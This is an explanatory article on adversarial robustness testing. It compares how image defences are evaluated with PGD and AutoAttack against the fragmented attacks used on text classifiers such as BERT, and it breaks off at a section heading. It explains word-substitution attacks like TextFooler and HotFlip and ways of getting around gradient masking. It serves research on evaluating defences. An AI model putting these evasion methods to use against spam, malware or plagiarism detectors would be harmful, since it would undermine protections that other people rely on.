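# Why text models have no standard adversarial attack, and whether testing defences against several attacks is enough

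## What does it mean to test a defence by attacking it?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody alters its inputs to make it fail. Research on it goes back to at least 2004 and grew quickly as neural networks came into wide use. Most of this work was on image classifiers at first, and it later spread to natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language. Spam filters and malware detectors face people who want them to fail, so developers have proposed many defences, which are changes to a model or its training meant to make errors harder to cause. Researchers test whether a defence works by attacking it.

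In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) gave the film review "Perfect performance by the actor" to a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive or negative. The classifier, a version of Google's language model BERT, labelled the review positive with 99% confidence. An attack program called TextFooler then replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", and the classifier labelled the new version negative with 100% confidence.

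The altered sentence is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model err without changing the correct answer. Fooling a model on a longer review may take several word replacements. In an example from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), replacing "incredible" with "astonishing", "masterful" with "proficient" and "developed" with "crafted" moved a classifier from 93% positive to 58% negative. "Proficient" is weaker praise than "masterful", but the review still ends with a warm recommendation, so "positive" remains the right label.

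### An attack is a search

Researchers must specify what a defence should withstand before they can test it. An attacker with complete freedom could replace a positive review with a negative one, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Researchers set the limits in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The threat model also protects the defender from irrelevant refutations. For example, an attack that uses typing errors doesn't refute a claim that a defence resists synonym substitution, though it may reveal something useful about the model.

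An attacker may want to cause any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The author of a malicious program gains only if the detector labels it harmless. With two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, only one wrong answer is possible, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

What the attacker may change is harder to pin down for text. A common solution gives every word a short list of permitted replacements. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on provable defences, writes a text as a sequence of words $w_1, \dots, w_N$ and gives each word $w_i$ a set $S(w_i)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours in an embedding space, a numerical map on which words with similar uses lie close together. Let $C_i$ be the attacker's choices at position $i$: the original word and its neighbours. The permitted versions of the text $x$ are then all the combinations of one choice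 per position,

$$S_{adv}(x) = C_1 \times C_2 \times \dots \times C_N.$$ The model $f$ is robust on $x$ if it gives the correct label $y$ for every text in that set. An attack looks for a single text in the set that gets a different label.

The set is finite, but it grows very fast. With eight replacements per word, a review of 20 words has $9^{20}$ permitted versions, about $10^{19}$. An attack can't try them all, so it needs a way to choose which to try. Morris and colleagues divide text attacks into four parts: a goal that defines success, a transformation that generates changes, constraints that rule some changes out, and a search method that picks among the rest. TextFooler's goal is any misclassification. It draws replacements from an embedding space, and its constraints discard candidates that are too far from the original word, belong to a different part of speech, or change the meaning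 of the whole sentence too much, as measured automatically. The search ranks the words by their influence on the model's output and works down the ranking, each time keeping the most damaging replacement. It stops when the predicted label changes or when it runs out of permitted changes.

This kind of search is greedy, meaning that it never goes back to check whether a different choice at the first word would have led to a better result. TextFooler can therefore miss an adversarial example that is well inside the permitted set.

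### What the attacker knows

The search also depends on what information the attacker can get from the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's loss (a number that rises as its answer gets worse) responds to small changes in the input. Since a language model represents each word as a list of numbers, the attacker can estimate the effect of swapping one word for another by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two words' lists. A single backward pass through the model is enough to rank many swaps. The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a nearly straight line between the two words. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, doubt that this usually holds, but add that the search tends to succeed anyway.

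With score access, the attacker can only submit texts and read the model's confidence in each class. TextFooler works this way. Each candidate text takes a query, but the scores show whether the last change helped. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted class. A replacement that lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 60% then looks the same as one that has no effect, because the label doesn't change. Researchers often call both kinds of access "black-box". Label-only attacks need many more queries than the others, and Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks on image classifiers can take more than 100,000.

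Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but a model tested only against a less informed attacker may still fail against a fully informed one.

A researcher can have this knowledge without using it. Someone with access to the model's weights can still run a static attack, which is fixed in advance without regard to the defence under test. In an adaptive attack, the researcher uses knowledge of the particular defence to design or tune the attack.

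### Three numbers from one experiment

Suppose a researcher has 100 film reviews with known labels. A model classifies 90 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The researcher runs an attack on those 90 and skips the other ten, which the model already gets wrong. The attack makes the model misclassify 63 of the 90, leaving 27 that it still classifies correctly.

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, here 27 out of 100, or 27%. NLP papers often call it accuracy under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal: 63 out of 90, or 70%. The three figures are tied together by

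$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}),$$

which gives 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27.

Papers use different denominators for the success rate. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses the convention above. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which studies attacks that carry over from one defended system to another, divides by the whole test set and counts every wrong answer. By that method, the same experiment has a success rate of 73% if the ten original mistakes stay mistakes. The three-point difference matters little here, but it grows as clean accuracy falls, so readers need to check the denominator before comparing success rates across papers.

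A low attack success rate can also make a poor model look good. Suppose a second defence has a clean accuracy of only 50%, and the attack flips 25 of the 50 reviews it classified correctly. Its attack success rate is 50%, which looks much better than the first model's 70%, but its robust accuracy is 25%, slightly worse than the first model's 27%. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, left generative language models out of their benchmark of text defences for a related reason. In their preliminary runs, Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B did worse than smaller classifiers on the unaltered texts, and Wang and Lin thought it would be misleading to report their robustness. Both models were small even at the time, so these results are weak evidence about what larger ones can do.

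### Why a failed attack proves so little

When an attack flips the model's label for a review, it has found a permitted change that fools the model. When an attack fails, either no such change exists or the search missed it.

Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness. A review is truly robust if the model answers correctly on every permitted version of it. No attack limited to permitted changes can flip such a review, so the survivors include every truly robust review, and possibly others that a better search would have flipped. In the example, the true figure is at most 27%, but the experiment doesn't rule out 20% or even zero. Only a proof that covers every permitted change can establish a lower bound above zero.

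Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the same point in terms of loss. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ when each input takes its worst permitted form, and $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ the average loss on the inputs that a particular attack $f$ finds. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

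$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f).$$

Testing with an attack can overestimate a defence's robustness but never underestimate it, because no attack can find anything worse than the worst case. Most test-set measurements can err in either direction. Ordinary accuracy on 100 reviews, for example, may be too high or too low by chance, and testing on more reviews shrinks that error. Even a million reviews would not correct the overestimate caused by a weak attack.

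A defence can score much lower under one attack than under another. Uesato and colleagues attacked five defences for image classifiers with a method that needs no gradients. Four of the five fell below 10% accuracy, including two that had scored 75% under earlier attacks.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) built a text "defence" that gives no real protection. They started with a classifier of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, whose accuracy was 88.96% on unaltered reviews and 17.82% under the TextFooler attack. They then divided the model's raw class scores by a small constant before converting them into probabilities. This pushes the model's confidence up to nearly 100% on almost every text, but the class with the highest score stays the same. The rescaled model therefore gives every text the same label as the original does,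 and has the same adversarial examples.

Under TextFooler, however, the overconfident model's accuracy was now 54.35%. TextFooler chooses word changes by how much they lower the model's confidence, and the rescaling had almost eliminated those drops. Raina and colleagues then rescaled the scores back to a sensible range, ran TextFooler on that version, and gave the resulting texts to the overconfident model. Its accuracy fell back to 17.82%. A label-only attack would have produced the same result on both models, since their labels are identical.

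Researchers call this effect gradient masking when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, and Raina and colleagues extend the idea to confidence scores. The effect can arise unintentionally. They found the same overconfidence in a model trained with a published method, and its accuracy under TextFooler fell from 56.54% to 18.36% after the same correction. Even the lower figure is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy under attack, because a stronger attack could reduce it further.

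Testing a defence with random changes can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker who searches for it deliberately may find it quickly. They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and they warn that attacks often fail because they were run incorrectly. Caution about interpreting failed attacks is now normal in at least some recent work. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests ways of cleaning up the images that AI agents receive, labels its accuracy under an adaptive attack as an upper bound.

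Attacks on text can also make a defence look weaker than it is, because a successful attack proves a weakness only if the correct answer is unchanged. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *TextGrad* that the query-based attacks common in NLP can produce ambiguous or invalid texts, some of which mislead human readers too. One source of the problem is the lists of words used as replacements. Roth and colleagues note that "fast" and "slow" can be close neighbours in an ordinary embedding space because they appear in similar contexts. If an attack swaps one for the other and researchers count the result as a success, measured robust accuracy may drop below the true value. Measured accuracy is therefore a reliable upper bound for a formally defined set of replacements, but its reliability for changes that keep the meaning depends on how well the attack's constraints preserve meaning.

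### One attack or several

Attacks also have a part in building defences. In adversarial training, developers run an attack while the model is learning and train it on the altered inputs with their original labels, so that it learns to resist them. Formally, they look for the parameters that minimise the average worst-case loss,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in S_{adv}(x)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y) \right],$$

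and because finding the worst text at every step costs too much, text versions usually settle for examples from an existing attack or for small changes to the words' numerical representations.

The choice of attack therefore matters a great deal. Morris and colleagues ran five attacks on a small sentiment classifier with a clean accuracy of 77.30%. Its accuracy fell to 64.57% under the mildest attack, a version of HotFlip, and to 2.23% under TextFooler. The five attacks permit different changes (two alter characters instead of whole words), so the figures don't all measure the same quantity. Still, a paper that reported only the HotFlip result would make the model look far more robust than one that reported only the TextFooler result.

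A field can limit this problem by agreeing on a standard attack and testing every defence against it under the same settings. For image classifiers, the standard attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss and brings it back within the permitted region after each step. Hou and colleagues observed in 2022 that NLP had no comparable framework. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) still describes research on language models as fragmented by application and by attack, and argues that this encourages defences that overfit to a single attack. Papers on text defences commonly report results against a handful of different attacks instead. Why has text never acquired a standard attack, and can testing against several non-standard ones serve the same purpose?

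## Why did computer vision settle on projected gradient descent?

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. In the most widely studied test of image defences, the attacker may change every number in the list, but none by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ (epsilon). This is the $\ell_\infty$ ("l-infinity") threat model, which takes its name from the mathematical norm that measures a change by its largest single component. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, the usual limit is 8/255. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may move to anything from 112 to 128. For a picture $x$, the permitted set is

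$$S(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

Researchers made these limits small enough that the correct label should stay the same for every picture in the set, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* (2020). Nobody then has to check whether "cat" is still the right answer for an altered picture. Croce and colleagues add that resisting such small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

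### Small steps inside a box

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches the permitted set by repeating one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the effect of each pixel on the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of each effect, so it moves every pixel by the same step size $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

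In this example, a picture has only two pixels, with values 0.50 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and we set $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.02$. So the first pixel must stay between 0.47 and 0.53, and the second between 0.17 and 0.23. Suppose the model's loss for pixel values $a$ and $b$ is $L = 1 + 100b(a - 0.51)$. This formula is much shorter than any real network's, so we can check each step by hand. Its gradient is $(100b,\ 100(a - 0.51))$.

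The gradient at the starting point is (20, −1). PGD raises the first pixel by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.02, which gives (0.52, 0.18). Both values are within their limits, so the projection changes nothing. The loss rises from 0.80 to 1.18.

At the new point, the gradient is (18, 1). The second pixel's gradient has changed sign, so PGD now raises both pixels, to (0.54, 0.20). The first pixel is past its limit, so the projection returns it to 0.53. The loss at (0.53, 0.20) is 1.40.

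An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full length $\varepsilon$. Here it would end at (0.53, 0.17) with a loss of 1.34, because it moves the second pixel the wrong way and has no later step to correct this. Two more steps of PGD reach (0.53, 0.23), where the loss is 1.46, the highest in the box.

Relying on FGSM could produce absurd results. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions a paper that reported 70% accuracy with $\varepsilon = 0.7$. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same flat grey, which no classifier can label, so the 70% reflected the weakness of the attack.

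### The case for a universal attack

Multi-step gradient attacks existed before 2017. Mądry and colleagues added an argument that one of them could stand in for a whole class.

The two-pixel box above has a single highest point, and PGD reaches it. The loss of a real network has many peaks, so a method that only climbs may stop on a low one. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran PGD from many random points in the box around the same picture, using pictures from MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They show the results of 100,000 starts for each of five pictures. The runs ended on different peaks, about as far apart as random points in the box, but the loss at those peaks was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the adversarially trained ones had much lower losses.

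From this they inferred that PGD could represent all first-order attacks, meaning those that use only gradients. If a network withstands PGD, they argued, other gradient-based attacks shouldn't do much better. They called this a conjecture and acknowledged that their random starts might have missed isolated peaks with far higher losses. They compared their approach to cryptography, where a scheme has to withstand only attackers with limited computing time.

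All 100,000 runs used the same method on the same loss, so their agreement is stronger evidence about PGD than about attacks with other designs. Mądry and colleagues also tested some other attacks. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 46.8% under PGD with a different loss function, and 45.8% under 20 steps of standard PGD, the strongest attack they tried on it. Restarts still made PGD more effective, even though the losses were so similar. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40 steps and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps.

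### One method for training and testing

Each step of adversarial training requires altering every picture, within permitted limits, so that the model does badly on it, and so does a robustness test. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for both. On CIFAR-10, they ran 7 PGD steps per picture in training and 20 in testing.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, gives a reason to expect this to work. If an attack finds the worst permitted picture, the gradient of the loss at that picture, taken with respect to the network's weights, shows how to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these networks, because their loss is not smooth everywhere, and PGD only approximates the worst picture. Even so, the worst-case loss fell steadily in the experiments.

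Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large $\varepsilon$ learned to handle the narrow range of pictures that this weaker attack produces, but had no robustness to PGD. A network trained on PGD might likewise have learned to resist PGD and little else, so Mądry and colleagues tried several other attacks. They also published their networks and challenged others to break them.

PGD also needed little compute. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the projection only clips each pixel to its limits. Researchers could run the same short procedure on any image classifier with usable gradients, and text researchers later tried to reproduce this advantage.

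### When gradients mislead

Some classifiers don't have usable gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the network receives the picture. Pixels at 0.53 and 0.531 both become 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But if an attacker moves the pixel from 0.53 to 0.56, the network receives 0.6. Adversarial examples still exist, and the rounding has enlarged a change of 0.03 to 0.1.

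This is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full access to the model, but seven relied on gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which the design of a defence can spoil its gradients, and built an attack technique for each:

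- Rounding and similar operations leave the gradient missing or wrong. The attacker runs the defence as usual, but computes the gradient as if the operation had left the picture unchanged, which is nearly true. They named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).
- Random changes to the picture or the network make the gradient differ from one run to the next. The attacker averages it over many runs.
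- Some defences pass the picture through a long loop of computation, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control on the way back. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables that avoid the loop.

With these techniques they completely broke six of the seven defences and partially broke the other. Four of the seven were left with 0% accuracy. The two defences that did not rely on masking were adversarial training with PGD and a close relative of it. Adversarial training with PGD had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with what Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

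Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms that should make a researcher distrust a defence's good score. An attack with access to gradients should do at least as well as one without, and an attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step. If either does worse, the gradient attack is probably stuck. It is probably also stuck if it may change the picture without limit and still falls short of 100% success, since it could turn every picture plain grey.

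A standard attack was available for the nine papers, but it gave misleading results in most of them. Researchers had to study each defence and adapt the attack to it, as Tramèr and colleagues did again in 2020 for 13 more vision defences.

### AutoAttack

Few researchers have time to analyse every new defence in detail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that anybody could run without tuning. They had found that even researchers who tried to follow published evaluation guidelines could test their defences incorrectly, and they traced many of PGD's failures to its step size and loss function.

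The user of PGD has to choose a step size, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size itself, so the user sets only the number of steps. It starts with $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the box, and checks its progress at preset steps. With a budget of 100 steps, the first three checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved between two checks while the step size stayed constant. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using the usual loss, and APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models.

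The usual loss, cross-entropy, causes trouble when a model is very confident. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Suppose a model gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, which convert to a probability of 87% for the top class. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no labels, as in the film-review experiment of Raina and colleagues, but it pushes the probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), works on the scores directly:

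$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, the result is −2/4, or −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The result is positive only when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

A third weakness was that most papers tested only with PGD or a weaker attack, and with nothing of a different kind. So Croce and Hein combined four attacks into one test, AutoAttack. Two are APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with a version of DLR that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed limit. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random, guided by the model's scores and without using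 gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The table shows why they wanted variety. It gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for three defences: the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues; *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, a 2019 method whose model turned out to be extremely confident; and k-winners-take-all, which lets only the strongest signals through in each layer.

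| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four combined | Originally published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Controlling Neural Level Sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

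APGD with cross-entropy barely lowered the overconfident model's accuracy, while two other attacks each cut it in half. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB did not change the classification of any picture, while Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced accuracy to 20.44%. In each row, accuracy under the combined attacks is lower than under any single attack, because the attacks succeed on partly different pictures.

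Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. On all but one, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had published. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One MNIST defence's accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. The exception was a model whose developers had attacked it with 180 restarts of a PGD variant, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure. AutoAttack also found lower accuracy than published in all nine tests of randomised defences.

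These results are fairly consistent with the 2017 conjecture. It was partly about the CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy under attack fell by three points after three years of better attacks. The MNIST model is a partial exception. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of APGD reduced it to 90.57%. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which Mądry and colleagues limited to attacks that use gradients, but it shows that withstanding every gradient attack may not be enough.

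Vision's standard attack, AutoAttack, is therefore itself an ensemble of four attacks. Under the agreed threat model, all four search the same set $S(x)$, so a success by any of them refutes the same claim about the same picture. Researchers can therefore combine the results into a single number and compare it across papers. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as the minimum that a new defence should face, and didn't claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

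### A public leaderboard

A shared test also needed somebody to run it. Croce and colleagues describe two earlier attempts. The site RobustML collected defences and relied on outsiders to attack them, but they didn't do so often enough. The benchmark DEEPSEC ran many attacks but reported average results, even though an attacker would use whichever one worked. Their own project, RobustBench, runs AutoAttack on each model independently of the model's inventors and publishes the results.

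RobustBench accepts only models that have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and contain no optimisation loop. These rules roughly exclude the three kinds of defence that Athalye and colleagues had found ways around. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works reliably on them. They acknowledge that excluding these defences could bias the leaderboard.

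The project also lets anyone submit an attack on a listed model. If the attack lowers the model's accuracy below AutoAttack's figure, the new result goes into a separate column headed "best known robust accuracy", which decides the ranking. AutoAttack flags results that look unreliable, to prompt people to try something else. Croce and colleagues also promised to replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning consistently beats it with a similar amount of computation.

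In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Its developers had trained it with 300 million synthetic images. The original model of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, with 44.04%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, counted 98 entries, none newer than 2024.

The runner-up shows why the second column matters. It is another adversarially trained model with the same design as the leader, but with an operation called MeanSparse inserted after training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have put it first. An adaptive attack then lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, using APGD with BPDA, the technique that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018. That drop was larger than the gain of about 1.5 percentage points that MeanSparse had added to the underlying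 model's AutoAttack score. The same thing happened to a second CIFAR-10 model (71.07% under AutoAttack without MeanSparse, 72.08% with it, and 68.94% after the adaptive attack) and to a model on RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes (42.67%, 44.78% and 42.25%). All of these figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that MeanSparse weakened the models, but they give no evidence that it strengthened them. Bunzel still names the 75.28% model as the most robust, based on its AutoAttack score.

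Corrections this large are uncommon. Outside evaluations have lowered the AutoAttack figure by more than one percentage point for only four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models, though many of the others may never have had thorough outside testing. The largest correction was to k-winners-take-all. Its published figure was 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. More runs of attack types already in AutoAttack, one of APGD and 30 of Square Attack, then lowered it to 7.40%.

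### What vision researchers still dispute

The original case for PGD rested partly on its loss curves, which rose quickly, levelled off and ended at similar values. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested whether such curves also indicate how robust a model is. He trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified pictures per network. Two adversarially trained networks differed substantially in robust accuracy, but their loss curves were similar and their gradients kept their direction about equally well. The number of steps needed to flip the label differed much more clearly between them. This is modest evidence, from one small architecture and one simple dataset, but it suggests that well-behaved loss curves can't replace measuring robust accuracy.

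Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to AutoAttack on three grounds. It tests each model at a single $\varepsilon$, although one model may be stronger against small changes and another against large ones. It doesn't show how much further a better attack could lower a model's accuracy. It also uses a fixed amount of computation, so a researcher can't choose a quicker estimate or a more thorough one.

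Their alternative uses attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest change that flips each picture's label. Suppose the smallest changes found for five pictures are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08. Two of the five survive at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and one survives at $\varepsilon = 0.06$, so a single experiment gives robust accuracy at every limit. Scionis and colleagues ran a large pool of such attacks and took the smallest change that any of them found for each picture. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier. They then built smaller ensembles that come as close to the frontier as possible for a given number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. They chose the ensembles using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others.

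The gain over AutoAttack depended on the norm. Under $\ell_2$, which limits the overall size of a change instead of the largest change to any pixel, an ensemble with 4,000 queries came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models, although AutoAttack can use more than 7,500. Under $\ell_\infty$, an ensemble with 12,000 queries did so on 10 of the 13, and every difference from AutoAttack was smaller than one percentage point on a scale where 100% means reaching the frontier. AutoAttack was already close to the best that this pool of attacks could do under $\ell_\infty$, the norm that most of the field uses. The pool contains only known attacks, so the true worst case may be worse than the frontier.

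The objection to a single $\varepsilon$ is stronger. When Scionis and colleagues varied the limit, all ten of their ImageNet models (ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs) moved by at least two places in the $\ell_\infty$ ranking. A model's leaderboard position at the agreed limit may therefore not hold at another. Their proposed replacement drops the fixed limit, but it still measures changes in a given norm, runs several attacks and takes the worst result for each picture. It also keeps much of the original method, since 7,500 of the 12,000 queries in the largest $\ell_\infty$ ensemble go to an adapted version of APGD.

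## Why does text have no agreed equivalent?

PGD works on pictures because a slightly changed pixel is still a valid pixel, so the attack can follow the gradient in small steps. AutoAttack could become a shared test because researchers had already agreed on which changes to a picture to allow, none of which should alter its correct label. Text lacks both advantages. A small step away from one word usually doesn't reach another word, and nobody has found a simple rule that separates rewordings that keep a text's correct label from those that change it.

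### A small step leads to no word

A word's vector, the list of numbers that represents it, usually has hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the problem. In this invented example, a classifier correctly labels "a good film" as positive, and the attacker may replace "good" with "solid" or "decent". The loss at a point $(a, b)$ is $L = 0.1a + b$.

| Word | Vector | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| good | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.55 |
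| solid | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.50 |
| decent | (0.4, 1.3) | 1.34 |

The gradient is (0.1, 1) everywhere, so PGD raises both numbers. With a step size of 0.1, it moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6), where the loss is 0.66. No word has that vector, and the nearest word is still "good", 0.14 away. Rounding to the nearest word returns the attack to (0.5, 0.5), so an attack that rounds after every step never leaves "good".

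Suppose the attacker rounds only after four steps. PGD is then at (0.9, 0.9), with a loss of 0.99. The nearest word is "solid", 0.51 away, compared with 0.57 for "good" and 0.64 for "decent". But the loss for "solid" is 0.50, lower than at the start, so rounding has undone all the progress and missed "decent", the only replacement that would have helped.

Stored pictures are discrete too, since pixels take only whole values, but words are much further apart. Rounding moves a pixel by at most half a level, while the usual CIFAR-10 limit lets it move by eight.

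Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, tested attacks that move the word vectors along the gradient and then pick the nearest words. The paper describes the typical output as word salad. One such attack lowered a classifier's accuracy on short Yelp reviews only from 96.8% to 93.0%, and the reviews that fooled the classifier scored just 34.6 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the original on which an unchanged text scores 100. HotFlip, which uses the gradient to compare swaps between real words, lowered accuracy to 92.5% by changing a single word per review, and its BLEU score was 92.6.

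HotFlip's approach would also have worked in the invented example. The difference between the vectors of "decent" and "good" is (−0.1, 0.8), and multiplying it by the gradient predicts a rise in loss of 0.79. This is exact because the example's loss is linear. On a real model the prediction can be wrong, and the best swap at one position may depend on the words chosen at others, but an attacker can always submit a candidate text and read the result. Because text is discrete, the search is slower and less reliable than PGD, but still possible. Researchers have proposed many ways to improve it, including gradient attacks such as TextGrad.

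### Sentences have no epsilon

We let the invented attacker choose only "solid" or "decent", but a real attack needs a rule for which replacements to allow.

For pictures, limiting the size of the change is enough to preserve what the picture shows. Xu and colleagues point out that a slightly changed picture of a panda is still a readable picture of a panda, whereas a small change to a sentence can make it incoherent or reverse its meaning. For example, adding the single word "not" can turn a claim into its opposite.

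Counting changed words doesn't solve this. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about texts of up to 50 words, some altered by one of nine word-substitution attacks. They found no correlation between the number of words changed and whether readers still gave the text its original label, though readers found texts with more changes more suspicious and less clear. Distance between word vectors doesn't solve it either, because words with opposite meanings can have similar vectors.

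Attack designers therefore combine several rules. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues sort these rules into four kinds and illustrate them with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text still means the same | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
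| Grammar | The text has no new grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | A line with many letters swapped for digits and symbols |
| Non-suspicion | A reader wouldn't suspect that somebody altered the text | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

The right combination of constraints depends on the attacker. A student who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs correct grammar. Someone distributing pirated documents may not need to hide the alterations, because readers who want the document won't mind them. Attacks that misspell words don't try to preserve grammar, and those that paraphrase whole sentences lose much of the overlap with the original wording.

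Even a change that preserves a text's meaning can change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern English from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Researchers who study different tasks or attackers can therefore have good reasons to choose different constraints.

### What human readers thought of the altered texts

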